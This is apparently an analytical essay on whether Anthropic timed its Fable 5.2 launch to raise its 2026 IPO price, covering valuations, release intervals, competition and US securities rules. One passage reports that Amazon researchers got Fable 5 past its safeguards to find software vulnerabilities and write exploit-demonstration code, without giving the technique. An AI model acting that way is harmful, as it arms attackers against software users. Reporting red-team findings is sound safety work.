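Rolfes (2026), in *The S-1 Expected to Price AI*, a note for the research firm PitchBook, calculated what would justify a valuation of $965 billion. If an investor wants a return of 12% a year and expects Anthropic's free cash flow to grow by 3% a year after 2030, the company would be worth about 11 times its annual free cash flow in 2030, since 1 ÷ (0.12 − 0.03) ≈ 11. Cash flow of $135 billion would make it worth $1.5 trillion in 2030, or about $950 billion in 2026 after discounting at 12% a year. To produce that much cash, Anthropic would need annual revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion by 2030,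 at least seven times its run-rate in mid-2026. Rolfes thought this optimistic and put the company's fair value at $550 billion to $875 billion in the central case and at most $1.65 trillion in the best case.

By early October, expectations had passed that best case. 凤凰网's *AI抛售潮冲击Anthropic IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Bloomberg report, put the peak at $2 trillion. The number was already in the news in mid-September, when Fortune ran an article on critics of that figure. It was the highest valuation people hoped for, and no investor had committed to paying it. The headline of Duprey's *Anthropic's $2.5 Trillion IPO Dream* (2026) gives a higher number, but the article starts from $2 trillion.

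Valuations first fell after the private meeting of 14 October, at which Anthropic told investors about its slower third quarter. According to Bloomberg, investors then gave the banks valuations of $1.4 trillion to $1.5 trillion. Rolfes's method shows why slower growth could lower valuations this much. Revenue that grows by 60% a year for four years ends up 6.6 times as large. At 50% a year, it ends up 5.1 times as large, which is 23% less. A valuation that depends on the final year's cash flow falls by about the same proportion, so $2 trillion would become about $1.5 trillion.

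Some news reports treated $1.5 trillion as Anthropic's own goal. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic may need to cut IPO ambitions as investors balk*, which relied on the Wall Street Journal, called it the valuation the company "had been targeting". Bloomberg described it as the upper end of what investors had told the banks. Some investors already thought it was too high. Michael Alfaro, chief investment officer of Gallo Partners, told Bloomberg before the market fell that Anthropic should aim for $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion if it wanted good-quality orders.

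### The elections and the market rout

The second fall was sudden. In the US elections of 3 November, voters strengthened politicians who were sceptical of the AI industry and approved measures that could delay data centre construction. On Thursday 5 November, the Nasdaq 100 index fell 6.4%. Its companies lost about $2.3 trillion in market value, the largest one-day loss on record, according to *Anthropic IPO Valuation Talks Drop to $1.3 Trillion* (2026). Other reports give a figure of $2.5 trillion, which is for the Nasdaq Composite, an index that covers many more companies.

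The election results affected Anthropic because its growth depended on other companies being able to build the hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing capacity it had promised to pay for. Investors also judge a new share partly by the prices of similar ones, so a fall in technology stocks lowers what they will pay for a company that has not yet listed.

Investors were worried about the cost of AI before the elections. Duprey reported that shares in Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, fell 8.8% in the week of the elections and 21.4% over the month, so most of the month's fall came earlier. CoreWeave, Nebius and Iren, which rent out computing power, had each lost about half their value in a month. Yet in election week Amazon's shares rose 7.9% and Microsoft's rose 1.7%. Anthropic, with its large spending commitments and recent operating loss, looked more like the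 companies whose shares had fallen sharply.

The Wall Street Journal reported on the day of the rout that three large investors who intended to buy shares thought the price had to come down. One of them suggested a value close to $1 trillion, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the story, *Anthropic IPO faces valuation cut after $2.5 trillion rout*. One prospective investor proposed raising $80 billion instead of $100 billion, and another mentioned a possible delay.

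The next day Bloomberg put the range under discussion at $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion, citing one person familiar with the talks. Some investors were considering bids as low as $1.1 trillion, according to *Anthropic's IPO Is Cratering* (Tangermann, 2026). Named fund managers also differed. David Rainville of Sycomore Asset Management thought Anthropic would easily find buyers at $1.2 trillion, while Max Kettner of HSBC considered anything below $1 trillion safer. Stephan Kemper of BNP Paribas expected a price at the bottom of the rumoured $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion range, or 10–15% below it.

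These estimates are probably lower than what investors would have paid, because anyone who hopes to buy shares has a reason to tell banks and newspapers that the price is too high. The lowest, $1 trillion, came from one unnamed investor on or just after the worst day for technology stocks in memory. Other prospective buyers told the Journal that they wanted to see October's results before assuming a large cut.

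All these falls came before 9 November, so the launch did not cause them, but they could have given Anthropic a reason to want good news. The Jerusalem Post reported on 6 November that Anthropic's executives and advisers would meet within days to consider their options, and Reuters found investors doubting that the company could keep to its timetable. But the rout came on a Thursday and the launch on the following Monday, so Anthropic could not have built or tested a model in response. At most, it could have moved the release of a nearly finished one by a few days.

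### Valuations from $1.02 trillion to $1.75 trillion

On 10 November, the day after the launch, Anthropic set its price range at $70 to $78 a share. Sorace (2026), in *Anthropic targets valuation around $1T in blockbuster AI IPO, below initial expectation*, reported that this valued the company at up to $1.02 trillion, compared with the $1.5 trillion discussed earlier. ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) put the value at about $1.3 trillion, and Nolan put it at up to $1.4 trillion. Nine days later, after the first day of trading, the Associated Press reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), 72% higher than Sorace's figure.

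Most of the difference comes from how shares are counted. Bercea's *Anthropic IPO* takes two counts from the final prospectus. About 13.22 billion shares would exist after the offering and a private sale alongside it, which values the company at $1.10 trillion at the final price of $83. Adding options, shares promised to employees and other commitments brings the count to about 18.14 billion and the value to about $1.5 trillion. Most news reports used this fully diluted count. Sorace's figure matches the first count, which was 13.09 billion before Anthropic enlarged the offering.

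On a fully diluted basis, Anthropic was worth $1.41 trillion at the top of the price range and about $1.76 trillion at the first day's close, about 25% more. A revised range does not explain the increase. Anthropic filed a third amendment on 17 November, but reports of the final price still compared it with the $70 to $78 range announced a week earlier.

The table below makes the estimates comparable by assuming that investors and reporters also had about 18.14 billion shares in mind. This is likely but not certain. If a valuation left out the money Anthropic was about to raise, it would imply a somewhat higher price per share. The May figure has no share price because the number of shares was different then.

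| Date in 2026 | Estimate or price | Fully diluted value | Per share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May | Private funding round | $965 billion | – | Anthropic |
| Early October | Highest expectation | $2 trillion | $110 | Bloomberg |
| After 14 October | Investors' advice to the banks | $1.4–1.5 trillion | $77–83 | Bloomberg |
| 5 November | Lowest of three investors' views | About $1 trillion | $55 | Wall Street Journal |
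| 6 November | Range under discussion | $1.2–1.3 trillion | $66–72 | Bloomberg |
| 10 November | Price range | $1.27–1.41 trillion | $70–78 | Anthropic, for the range |
| 18 November | Final price | $1.51 trillion | $83 | Anthropic, for the price |
| 19 November | First trade | $2.02 trillion | $111.50 | Bercea |
| 19 November | First day's close | $1.76 trillion | About $97 | Associated Press, for the gain |

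The table shows that the final price was at the top of the range investors had given the banks in October, before the rout, so Anthropic did not have to settle for much less than it wanted. Kemper, Rainville and Alfaro had all suggested lower prices.

The first trade, at about 11:50 a.m. in New York, was 34% above the offering price and briefly returned Anthropic's valuation to the $2 trillion of early October. The shares closed 17% above the offering price, about 13% below the first trade. Within a week they were trading below $83, as Terrats reported in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were about 45% above that level, at roughly $120, according to another Fortune article, *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). With the same share count, that price values Anthropic at nearly $2.2 trillion, more than the highest estimate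 before the listing.

### What a higher price was worth

Anthropic and its seven co-founders, the only existing shareholders to sell in the offering, sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for $81.3 billion. If the price had been 10% lower, at $74.70, the same shares would have brought in $8.1 billion less. Anthropic would have received about $7.9 billion less, and the co-founders about $200 million less.

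The banks also used their full option to buy another 147 million shares from Anthropic at the offering price. That brought the sale to 1.127 billion shares and $93.5 billion, of which Anthropic received $91.6 billion before fees. At a 10% lower price, the enlarged sale would have raised $9.4 billion less.

Seven companies, including Google and Nvidia, bought another $26 billion of non-voting shares in the private sale, also at $83. They had agreed on the total before anyone knew the final price. At a lower price they would have paid the same amount, but Anthropic would have had to give them about 348 million shares instead of 313 million, leaving existing owners with a smaller part of the company.

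Eight billion dollars was a large sum even for Anthropic, enough to cover about six weeks of the computing and other commitments that fell due in the year after September. This gave the company a financial reason to try to lift the price by even a few percent, including by launching a good model before investors placed their orders. But Anthropic had ample cash and credit, so it could have carried on without the extra money.

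For people who already owned shares, the price that mattered depended on when they could sell. Bercea reports that the co-founders had to keep most of their shares for up to a year, so the price in late 2027 mattered more to them than the offering price. Employees, former employees and directors other than the founders could sell up to 315 million shares at the market price on the first day of trading. If they sold the full amount at around $83 a share, a 10% difference in the price would change their proceeds by $2.6 billion.

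Anthropic could apparently have charged more for its shares. Buyers in the offering had gained about $14 a share by the first day's close, or roughly $16 billion on all 1.127 billion shares. A company trying to make as much money as possible from the launch would have wanted some of that gain. Still, the shares fell below $83 within a week, so the first day's close is a poor guide to what large investors would have agreed to pay.

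### Whether the launch moved the price

Economists usually test a question like this with an event study. They first estimate how much a share normally moves when the whole market moves, a number called beta. They then subtract the expected move from the actual one on the day of the news:

abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

If Anthropic had already been trading on 9 November, with a beta of 1.5, a 1% rise in the market that day should have meant a 1.5% rise in its shares. If the shares had risen 4% instead, the abnormal return would have been 2.5%. The last step is to compare this return with the share's ordinary daily moves. It would be weak evidence that the launch mattered if the share often moved 3% a day for no obvious reason, but strong evidence if it rarely moved more than 0.5%.

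Nobody can do this for Fable 5.2, because Anthropic's shares did not trade until ten days after the launch. There are no market prices from the morning and evening of 9 November to compare, and no trading history from which to estimate beta. Unofficial prices are a poor substitute, because Anthropic had warned people to assume that any public offer of its shares before the IPO was invalid.

Amazon was a listed company that owned part of Anthropic, but its share price would be a poor measure of how the launch affected Anthropic's value. Amazon's stake after the offering was 14.6% of the existing shares, worth about $160 billion at $83 each. If the launch had raised Anthropic's value by 10%, Amazon would have gained $16 billion. That is well under 1% of Amazon's own value, and its shares often move more than that in a day. Amazon also sells Anthropic's models through its cloud service, so a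 successful launch could help it without changing the value of its stake.

A rougher test is to compare the last estimate before the launch with the first figure after it. The midpoint of Bloomberg's range on 6 November was $1.25 trillion. The midpoint of the price range on 10 November was $74 a share, or $1.34 trillion fully diluted, which is 7% higher. The final price was 12% above that midpoint.

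The 7% rise has at least three possible explanations other than the launch, though it looks like the best evidence that the launch helped. Bloomberg's figure came from what buyers who wanted a low price were saying, while the company and its banks chose the range. The two figures may also be based on different share counts. The filing that set the range also included October's higher run-rate revenue.

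Reuters had reported before the launch that investors were eager to see that revenue figure. A source had told the Journal by 5 November that it was above $80 billion, so the official number was not a complete surprise, but a figure confirmed in a filing is more reliable than a leaked one. In that week's reports, investors asked for a lower valuation, a smaller offering, a delay or the October figures, but none asked for a new model.

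Other news also moved share prices during those days, in both directions. On launch day, Nvidia's shares closed more than 4% lower after its board opened an investigation into reports that Chinese intelligence had targeted its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Nvidia's leadership then changed during Anthropic's roadshow, which *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) gave as one reason for uncertainty about the AI industry. Nvidia was one of Anthropic's main suppliers and was about to buy roughly $10 billion of its shares. By the morning of 19 November the mood had improved, and *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that contracts that track the Nasdaq 100 had risen 1.9% overnight. An event study has to remove the effect of such news, and there was too much of it over the nine days to do so.

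Anthropic sent its banks terms late on 9 November and then withdrew them, which makes the comparison harder still. The document offered 867 million shares at $70 to $80, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (2026). If it was an older draft, Anthropic had planned a slightly higher range before the launch and lowered it afterwards, whereas a successful launch should have raised it. The document may equally have contained a simple mistake. Bot Mutiny cites a report by The Information that outside lawyers had sent the wrong documents, and notes that Reuters could not find out what was wrong with the figures.

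The closest substitute for the missing share price would be hourly prices from 9 November in a prediction market on Anthropic's valuation. The odds that *Anthropic IPO Preview* quoted earlier in the year were on which month Anthropic would list, so they do not help here.

Investors' statements from the end of the roadshow don't point to the launch either. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer of Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the valuation was "too rich for our tastes" and mentioned doubts about how well Anthropic could protect its business from competitors. Fund manager Ken Fisher advised caution about buying any company's shares at its IPO. But both were explaining why they were wary, and investors who placed large orders may have had the new model in mind. Compton (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, blowing past target range*, attributed the high price to strong demand for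 Claude models and the programming tool Claude Code, which had been selling well long before version 5.2.

A launch also changes a company's valuation only to the extent that it surprises investors. Anthropic had released version 5.1 just ten weeks earlier, and investors who paid for its future growth already expected better models. They could still have been surprised by how much better version 5.2 was, or by how cheap it was. If it had persuaded them that Anthropic's revenue would be permanently 10% higher, and they had raised their valuations in proportion, the sale would have brought in about $8 billion more. That would be a large reward for a well-timed launch, but a 10% rise would be too small to detect among estimates that ranged from $1 trillion to $1.5 trillion in the weeks before the listing.

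## Whether the launch date was unusual

The 9 November launch date was not unusual given Anthropic's release history. The company's top models had been coming out 42 to 84 days apart, and Fable 5.2 came out 69 days after Fable 5.1. This makes a rushed or long-delayed launch less likely, but the intervals varied enough that a shift of a week or two would not stand out.

### Anthropic's release calendar

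Anthropic sells several lines of models, from the small, cheap Haiku through Sonnet and Opus to Fable. All but the last of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which cover its apps. The last comes from its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), which are for developers.

| Date | Model | Days since the previous release | Days since the last model in the same line |
|---|---|---|---|
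| 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.5 | – | – |
| 15 October 2025 | Haiku 4.5 | 16 | – |
| 24 November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | 40 | – |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | 73 | 73 |
| 17 February 2026 | Sonnet 4.6 | 12 | 141 |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | 58 | 70 |
| 28 May 2026 | Opus 4.8 | 42 | 42 |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 | – |
| 30 June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | 21 | 133 |
| 24 July 2026 | Opus 5 | 24 | 57 |
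| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | 39 | 84 |
| 22 September 2026 | Opus 5.5 | 21 | 60 |
| 28 September 2026 | Sonnet 5.5 | 6 | 90 |
| 7 October 2026 | Haiku 5.5 | 9 | 357 |
| 9 November 2026 | Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 33 | 69 |

The table leaves out Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says Anthropic gave the model to a small group in early April.

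The 14 gaps between releases average 29 days, so the 33-day gap before Fable 5.2 was ordinary. Releases came every 40 days on average up to 28 May and every 21 days after that. Anthropic submitted its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, around when the pace changed, but the coming listing doesn't seem to have sped up every model line. The gaps between Opus releases were 73, 70 and 42 days before June and 57 and 60 days after. Most of the extra releases came from the new Fable line and from updates to Sonnet and Haiku, and the existing Haiku was almost a year old.

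Fable has had only two gaps between releases, of 84 and 69 days, which is too few to define a schedule. But Opus was the best model that Anthropic sold to everyone until June, so its five gaps are a reasonable guide to how often the company replaces a top model. The seven gaps average 65 days. Counting 65 days from the release of Fable 5.1 gives 5 November, four days before Fable 5.2 came out, so someone could have predicted a launch in early November without knowing about the share sale. The shortest and longest gaps would have put the launch on 13 October and 24 November.

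The 69-day gap is the median of the seven gaps, and we would expect a short one if Anthropic had hurried the model out to meet the roadshow. Anthropic could still have hurried, since a model that needed 90 days of work could also come out after 69.

Anthropic may have moved the launch to Monday to keep it separate from the opening of the roadshow on Tuesday 10 November. It had launched both earlier Fable versions on a Tuesday. But the evidence is weak, because the company launched four of the 15 models in the table on Mondays, including Opus 4.5 in November 2025, when it had no listing under way.

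### The odds of a coincidence

If Anthropic ignored the listing when it scheduled its models, the chance that a launch would still fall in the last few days before the first trade depends on how often it launches models. If releases come at regular intervals of g days, a window of w days contains one with probability w/g, as long as w is shorter than g. If they come at random, averaging one every g days, the chance of at least one in the window is 1 − exp(−w/g).

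The launch came ten days before trading began, so w is 10. The right value of g depends on which releases count.

| Releases counted | Average gap | Chance if regular | Chance if random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable only | 76.5 days | 13% | 12% |
| Opus only | 60 days | 17% | 15% |
| All 15 releases | 29 days | 34% | 29% |
| All releases after 28 May | 21 days | 48% | 38% |

Anthropic tends to bunch its releases, so they are neither evenly spaced nor random. Counting days directly avoids having to assume either pattern. Of the 406 days from 30 September 2025 to 9 November 2026, 135 (33%) fell within ten days after a release.

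The fair figure is probably nearer a third than an eighth, because a launch from any model line could have raised the same suspicion. Reporters did not distinguish between the lines, and Reuters also used the words "ahead of a planned IPO" for Haiku 5.5 in October. Using only the Fable row would be stricter, since investors would care more about a new top model than about a new Haiku.

These figures give the chance of such a date if the listing played no part, not the probability that the date was a coincidence. To judge between the two explanations, we also need the chance of such a date if Anthropic did time the launch, and some idea of how likely deliberate timing seemed beforehand. If deliberate timing would certainly have put the launch in those ten days, the date is 7.7 times as likely under deliberate timing as under coincidence when we count only Fable releases, and 2.9 times as likely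 when we count every release. A reader who initially gave deliberate timing a one in four chance would raise that to 72% in the first case and 49% in the second.

Even those figures are too high, because the ten-day window was chosen after the launch. The listing had five public steps between 26 October and 19 November: the prospectus, its first amendment, the roadshow, the final price and the first trade. Someone would have found a launch in the ten days before any of these suspicious. The five windows together cover the 34 days from 16 October to 18 November, and a regular Fable launch would fall in that period 44% of the time. Using that figure, the same reader's estimate would rise from 25% to only 43%.

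It would also be a mistake to narrow the window to a single day, because a launch three or five days before the roadshow would have raised the same question. Fable 5.2 came out one day before the roadshow. The chance of a Fable launch on that exact day was about 1.3%, the same as for any other day.

The press had already linked a Fable launch to the listing in June. On the day Fable 5 came out, the headline of Constantin's article placed the launch "days before a potential record IPO", though Anthropic's shares did not trade until more than five months later. The listing took so long to prepare that almost any model released in the second half of 2026 could have had a similar headline.

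### Two dates that Anthropic could move

Anthropic could move both the launch and the listing, but the formulas treat the listing date as fixed and measure the launch against it. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*, published the day after the confidential draft, said the company could list in mid-August if it followed the timetable of SpaceX, which was also going public. Axios added that Anthropic was one of the few companies able to list in any market at any time. Other forecasters thought late September or October more likely.

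A mid-August listing would have come about three weeks after Opus 5, a late September one days after Opus 5.5, and a mid-October one about a week after Haiku 5.5. A listing on roughly half of the possible days between 2 September and 9 November would have come within ten days after a new model, and critics would then have asked about a different launch.

Anthropic's control over both dates also makes deliberate coordination easier. The company could have planned the model's launch first and then timed the prospectus filing so that the roadshow followed it. The model would still have come out on its usual schedule, so the release calendar is fairly good evidence that Anthropic did not bring the launch forward by a month or more, but almost no evidence on whether it timed the listing around the launch.

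The two dates may also have had a common cause. Companies avoid selling shares or launching big products in the holiday season, so a firm with a listing and a model nearly ready in the autumn would want to finish both before Thanksgiving.

### Why Anthropic needed a new Fable

Anthropic had a good reason, unrelated to investors, to replace Fable 5.1. Its own cheaper model, Opus 5.5, had overtaken it. When Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September, Anthropic said it performed at the level of Fable 5.1 on most work. In the comparison table published with version 5.2, however, Opus 5.5 did better on 11 of the 12 lines that include a score for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 also cost two and a half times as much per token, so for the 48 days after Opus 5.5 came out, most customers had little reason to buy Anthropic's most expensive public model.

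OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had also overtaken Fable 5.1, beating it on seven of the 11 lines in the same table where both have scores, including both coding tests. Fable 5.2 beat Astra on all 11. Anthropic selected the tests, and a large improvement helped its announcement, but the company had no obvious interest in making a model it was still selling look weak.

The price cut fits this explanation, since it took Fable from the same standard prices as Astra to 20% below them. In September, Anthropic had priced Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, also 20% below the model it replaced. On 7 October it halved the price of cached text on Sonnet 5.5. The November cut therefore continued a policy that Anthropic had begun well before the prospectus became public.

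Google added to the pressure by announcing Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, 12 days before Fable 5.2. Franzen reported that Google first gave Carbon only to selected cybersecurity defenders and that it was still in limited release on 9 November. Most developers who wanted a Gemini 4 model had to use another version, Argon. This gave Anthropic a chance to sell a comparable model widely before Google opened Carbon to everyone. Meta had also priced its Muse Wonder model at the same rates as Opus 5.5, which were half those of Fable 5.2. AFP named cheaper Chinese models as a further threat to Anthropic, although they compete more directly with Opus and Haiku than with a model meant for the hardest technical work.

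Competition explains why Anthropic wanted a better Fable that autumn, but it explains less well why the launch came on 9 November. It has the same weakness as the listing explanation, because the large AI companies release models so often that nearly every launch comes soon after a rival's, and anyone could afterwards call the nearest one the cause. Google's announcement came 12 days before the launch and, as with the market rout, that was only enough time for Anthropic to change the release date of a nearly finished model.

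There is some evidence that Anthropic planned the date further ahead than that. The model became available on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services on the same day as on Anthropic's own platform, which takes preparation by three other companies. Before launching Fable 5 in June, Anthropic spent a month with twice its usual number of researchers and engineers working on safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks.

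### The government's power over release dates

Since June, Anthropic had also had to consider what the US government might do after a launch. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the company's account. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. When the government learned of this, it imposed the export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The controls took effect on 12 June, three days after the models' launch, and Anthropic withdrew both models from everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

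Anthropic argued that the finding was minor because every weaker model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, an automated filter for dangerous requests, that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The government let a group of US organisations return to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable came back the next day, after 19 days off the market. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. "Approve" suggests that the government had more control than a voluntary arrangement would give it.

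The 19-day withdrawal may explain why the first Fable gap was the longest of the seven. If it delayed version 5.1 by the full 19 days, which is only a guess, the gap would otherwise have been 65 days, the same as the average.

It also made a launch just before the roadshow risky. If the government had acted as quickly as it did in June, Anthropic would have lost its new model on 12 November, two days after it began meeting investors and six days before it priced its shares. It would have had to explain the loss to investors and perhaps amend the prospectus. A company concerned only with the share price might have preferred to wait until 20 November, when it would already have sold the shares. Anthropic either thought the benefit of launching earlier was worth the risk or had reason to believe the government would not object.

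A reason of the second kind could have come from early government testing. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order asking officials to design a voluntary scheme for giving the government early access to powerful models. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* described this as access 30 days before general release. The order's text, as quoted in the newsletter essay *Fables*, instead sets the period at "up to 30 days" before a company gives the model to "other trusted partners", which may happen well before public release. The essay regarded OpenAI's staggered release of GPT-5.6 that summer as a preview of how the scheme would work.

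It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 went through the scheme, or when. On 30 June Anthropic promised to give the government early access to models that "materially advance the capability frontier" in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. Mythos 5.2 seems to qualify, because in Anthropic's tests its score for rediscovering known software flaws rose from 78.3% to 89.6%, and its score on a set of simulated cyberattacks from 61.7% to 76.3%. If Anthropic kept its promise, some officials had Mythos 5.2 before 9 November.

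Other outsiders certainly had early access. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of the system card, which include tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Engineers at the software companies Vercel and Datadog had also used Fable 5.2 by launch day.

If officials had access to the model for the 30 days before 9 November, they had it by 10 October. Anthropic would then have had a nearly finished Fable 5.2 before it told investors about its slow third quarter on 14 October and before their valuations began to fall, so it could not have started the release process in response to either. A review of a few days would leave that possibility open. A long review would also have made the exact launch date partly the government's choice, since Anthropic would have had to wait for officials to finish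 or release the model without their agreement.

### The proof announced the day after trading began

If Anthropic had been moving good news forward to impress investors, it would have had a reason to include everything it could in the launch announcement. The announcement did list many achievements. Anthropic wrote that during testing the models had solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch, in addition to the computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

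A more famous result came 11 days later, on 20 November, the day after trading began. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found the proof with Claude. The newsletter Understanding AI called the hypothesis "math's most famous problem". Anthropic had set its share price two days before the proof's release, so the proof could not have affected what the company received from the sale.

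The proof's release on the second day of trading counts a little against the idea that Anthropic arranged its announcements to raise the offering price, because the proof would have been the most striking item in the launch announcement or a roadshow presentation. But the timing is useful evidence only if the company had the proof early enough to choose when to release it, and a mathematician may have finished it that week. Lawyers might also have advised waiting, because securities law limits publicity during an offering. And for employees who could sell shares at the market price, good news on the second day of trading was worth more than the same news a week earlier.

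It is also easy to see a pattern in the timing because Anthropic made announcements both before and after the listing. A critic could say that the company launched Fable 5.2 early to raise the offering price and held back the proof to support the shares once they were trading. But a critic could make the same argument if Anthropic had announced the proof on 9 November and released the model on the 20th.

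## Securities law and studies of other companies' listings

US securities law limits what a company may say publicly while it is selling shares, but it allows ordinary product news. Anthropic could release Fable 5.2 the day before its roadshow and advertise it to customers, as long as the announcement was not part of selling the shares. The law also gave the company a reason to publish the news before investors paid for their shares.

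### The ban on offers outside the prospectus

Under Section 5 of the Securities Act of 1933, a company may not offer its shares to the general public before it files its registration statement. After filing, it may make offers in conversation, but a written or broadcast offer has to be a prospectus that meets the SEC's requirements. It may not complete a sale until the registration takes effect. A confidential draft does not count as a filing, so the complete ban on public offers applied to Anthropic until 26 October. The limits on written offers then applied until after the launch on 9 November.

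An exception allows a company to ask large institutions, before it files, whether they are interested. This exception probably covered the private meeting on 14 October, where Anthropic told investors about its third quarter.

Since 1957 the SEC has warned that publicity can count as an offer if it stirs up public interest in a company that is about to sell shares, even if it never mentions the shares. Lawyers call breaking the limits on such publicity gun-jumping. In 2004 Salesforce postponed its listing by several weeks after its chief executive, Marc Benioff, let a New York Times reporter follow him during the offering. That year Playboy also published an interview with Google's founders shortly before Google's listing, and Google dealt with the problem by adding the whole interview to its prospectus. In both cases the problem arose from executives talking about their company, not from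 a product launch.

After a breach, buyers may sue within a year to return their shares for the price they paid plus interest. For Anthropic, that could have meant refunding much of a $93.5 billion sale, so its lawyers had good reason to check the launch announcement carefully. A refund benefits buyers only when the shares trade below the offering price, as they did within a week of the listing, according to Terrats's report in Fortune.

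The SEC also exempts anything a company publishes more than 30 days before it files, if the company does not mention the offering and takes reasonable steps to stop the material from circulating further in those 30 days. Anthropic's cut-off was 26 September. Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 came out before then, but Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 came out later and needed another legal basis.

### Product news under Rule 169

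The most obvious basis is Rule 169, a safe harbour (a set of conditions that protects anyone who meets them) for companies that do not yet report to the SEC. The eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, gives the text in *§ 230.169 Exemption from sections 2(a)(10) and 5(c) of the Act*. Under the rule, regularly released "factual business information" is not an offer of shares. That term includes advertisements and other information about a company's products.

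The company needs to have published similar information before in the ordinary course of business. Anthropic met this condition because it had announced 14 other models since September 2025.

The timing, manner and form of the release must also be consistent "in material respects" with earlier ones. The timing was consistent, since the 69 days between Fable 5.1 and 5.2 were typical for Anthropic's top models. The form was also consistent, since Anthropic had released Fable and Mythos together in September too. TMTPost's *最强模型Fable 5.1发布，Anthropic要用降价换IPO*, an article from the Chinese trade press, described that launch in much the same terms as reporters later used for the November one. In the headline, TMTPost accused Anthropic of cutting prices to win its IPO, so that suspicion was at least two months old when version 5.2 came out.

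The information must be meant for people such as customers and suppliers, not for people in their role as investors. The employees or agents who publish it must be those who normally do so. The capabilities, prices and access rules at the start of Anthropic's announcement are useful to customers. The test is whom the company intended to reach, although investors read such pages too. A launch event for fund managers, or a speech by the finance chief about what Fable would do for profits, would have been much harder to defend.

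Benchmark scores fit Rule 169 fairly well because they report the results of tests the company has already run. Anthropic could tell customers that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on a coding test, but the rule would not have protected a forecast that the model would double revenue. Rule 168, a neighbouring safe harbour in the Code of Federal Regulations (2022), covers "forward-looking information" as well as factual information, but only companies that already report to the SEC can use it.

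The safe harbour does not cover a communication that contains information about the offering, or one that the company releases as part of its offering activities. Nor does it apply if the release is part of "a plan or scheme to evade" section 5. Anthropic could therefore have lost this protection if it had an internal plan to use the launch to sell shares. Choosing a convenient date is not obviously equivalent to such a plan, and a company that released a finished product on its normal schedule would have a good defence even if its executives were pleased about the timing.

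Missing one of Rule 169's conditions would not by itself have made the launch illegal. The rule is not the only legal basis for such an announcement, and Anthropic could still have argued that one written for software developers was not an offer of shares.

These rules help explain why Anthropic said nothing in November about its choice of launch date. If it had mentioned the offering in its launch announcement, even to deny a connection, it would have lost the safe harbour for that announcement. Its silence is therefore almost no evidence of whether the two were connected. The launch's ordinary timing is also slightly weaker evidence that they were unconnected than it seems, because any company preparing to list has a legal reason to keep to its usual schedule.

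SEC chairman Paul Atkins said in May that he would welcome reform of the gun-jumping rules, which the agency had not updated for more than 20 years, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Chairman Eyes ‘Gun-Jumping’ Rule Changes to Spur More IPOs* (2026). The SEC separately proposed changes to share offerings that spring. The law firm Maynard Nexsen expected those changes to affect offerings in 2027 at the earliest, according to its note *SEC Proposes to Fundamentally Reshape the Rules Governing Public Company Reporting*.

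### Free writing prospectuses and the roadshow

Under Rule 433, a company can promote its shares in writing outside the main prospectus by using a free writing prospectus. This can be almost any written communication, including an email, a web page or a recorded video. It must include a notice telling investors where to find the full prospectus, and it may not conflict with that prospectus. The company generally has to file it with the SEC by the day it first uses it.

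Anthropic could not have used a free writing prospectus on launch day. A company making its first public offering must first file a prospectus with a price range, and Anthropic did not file its range until 10 November. The launch announcement would therefore have been unlawful if it had been an offer of shares, whereas waiting one day would have allowed the company to use a free writing prospectus. This suggests that Anthropic's lawyers were confident the announcement counted as product news.

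Anthropic worded its notices about the offering differently from its product announcements. In June it announced its confidential draft under Rule 135, which permits a short notice of a planned offering, and added that the notice was "not an offer to sell securities". When it announced the final price in November, it told readers to get the prospectus from Goldman Sachs or Morgan Stanley. Such language is standard in a notice about a share sale but would be out of place in a product announcement.

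The roadshow is different because everything a company presents there is meant to sell shares. The SEC treats a live presentation as an oral offer, so the company does not have to file slides it shows but does not hand out. In an initial public offering, the company must file a recorded roadshow unless it makes a version available to everyone.

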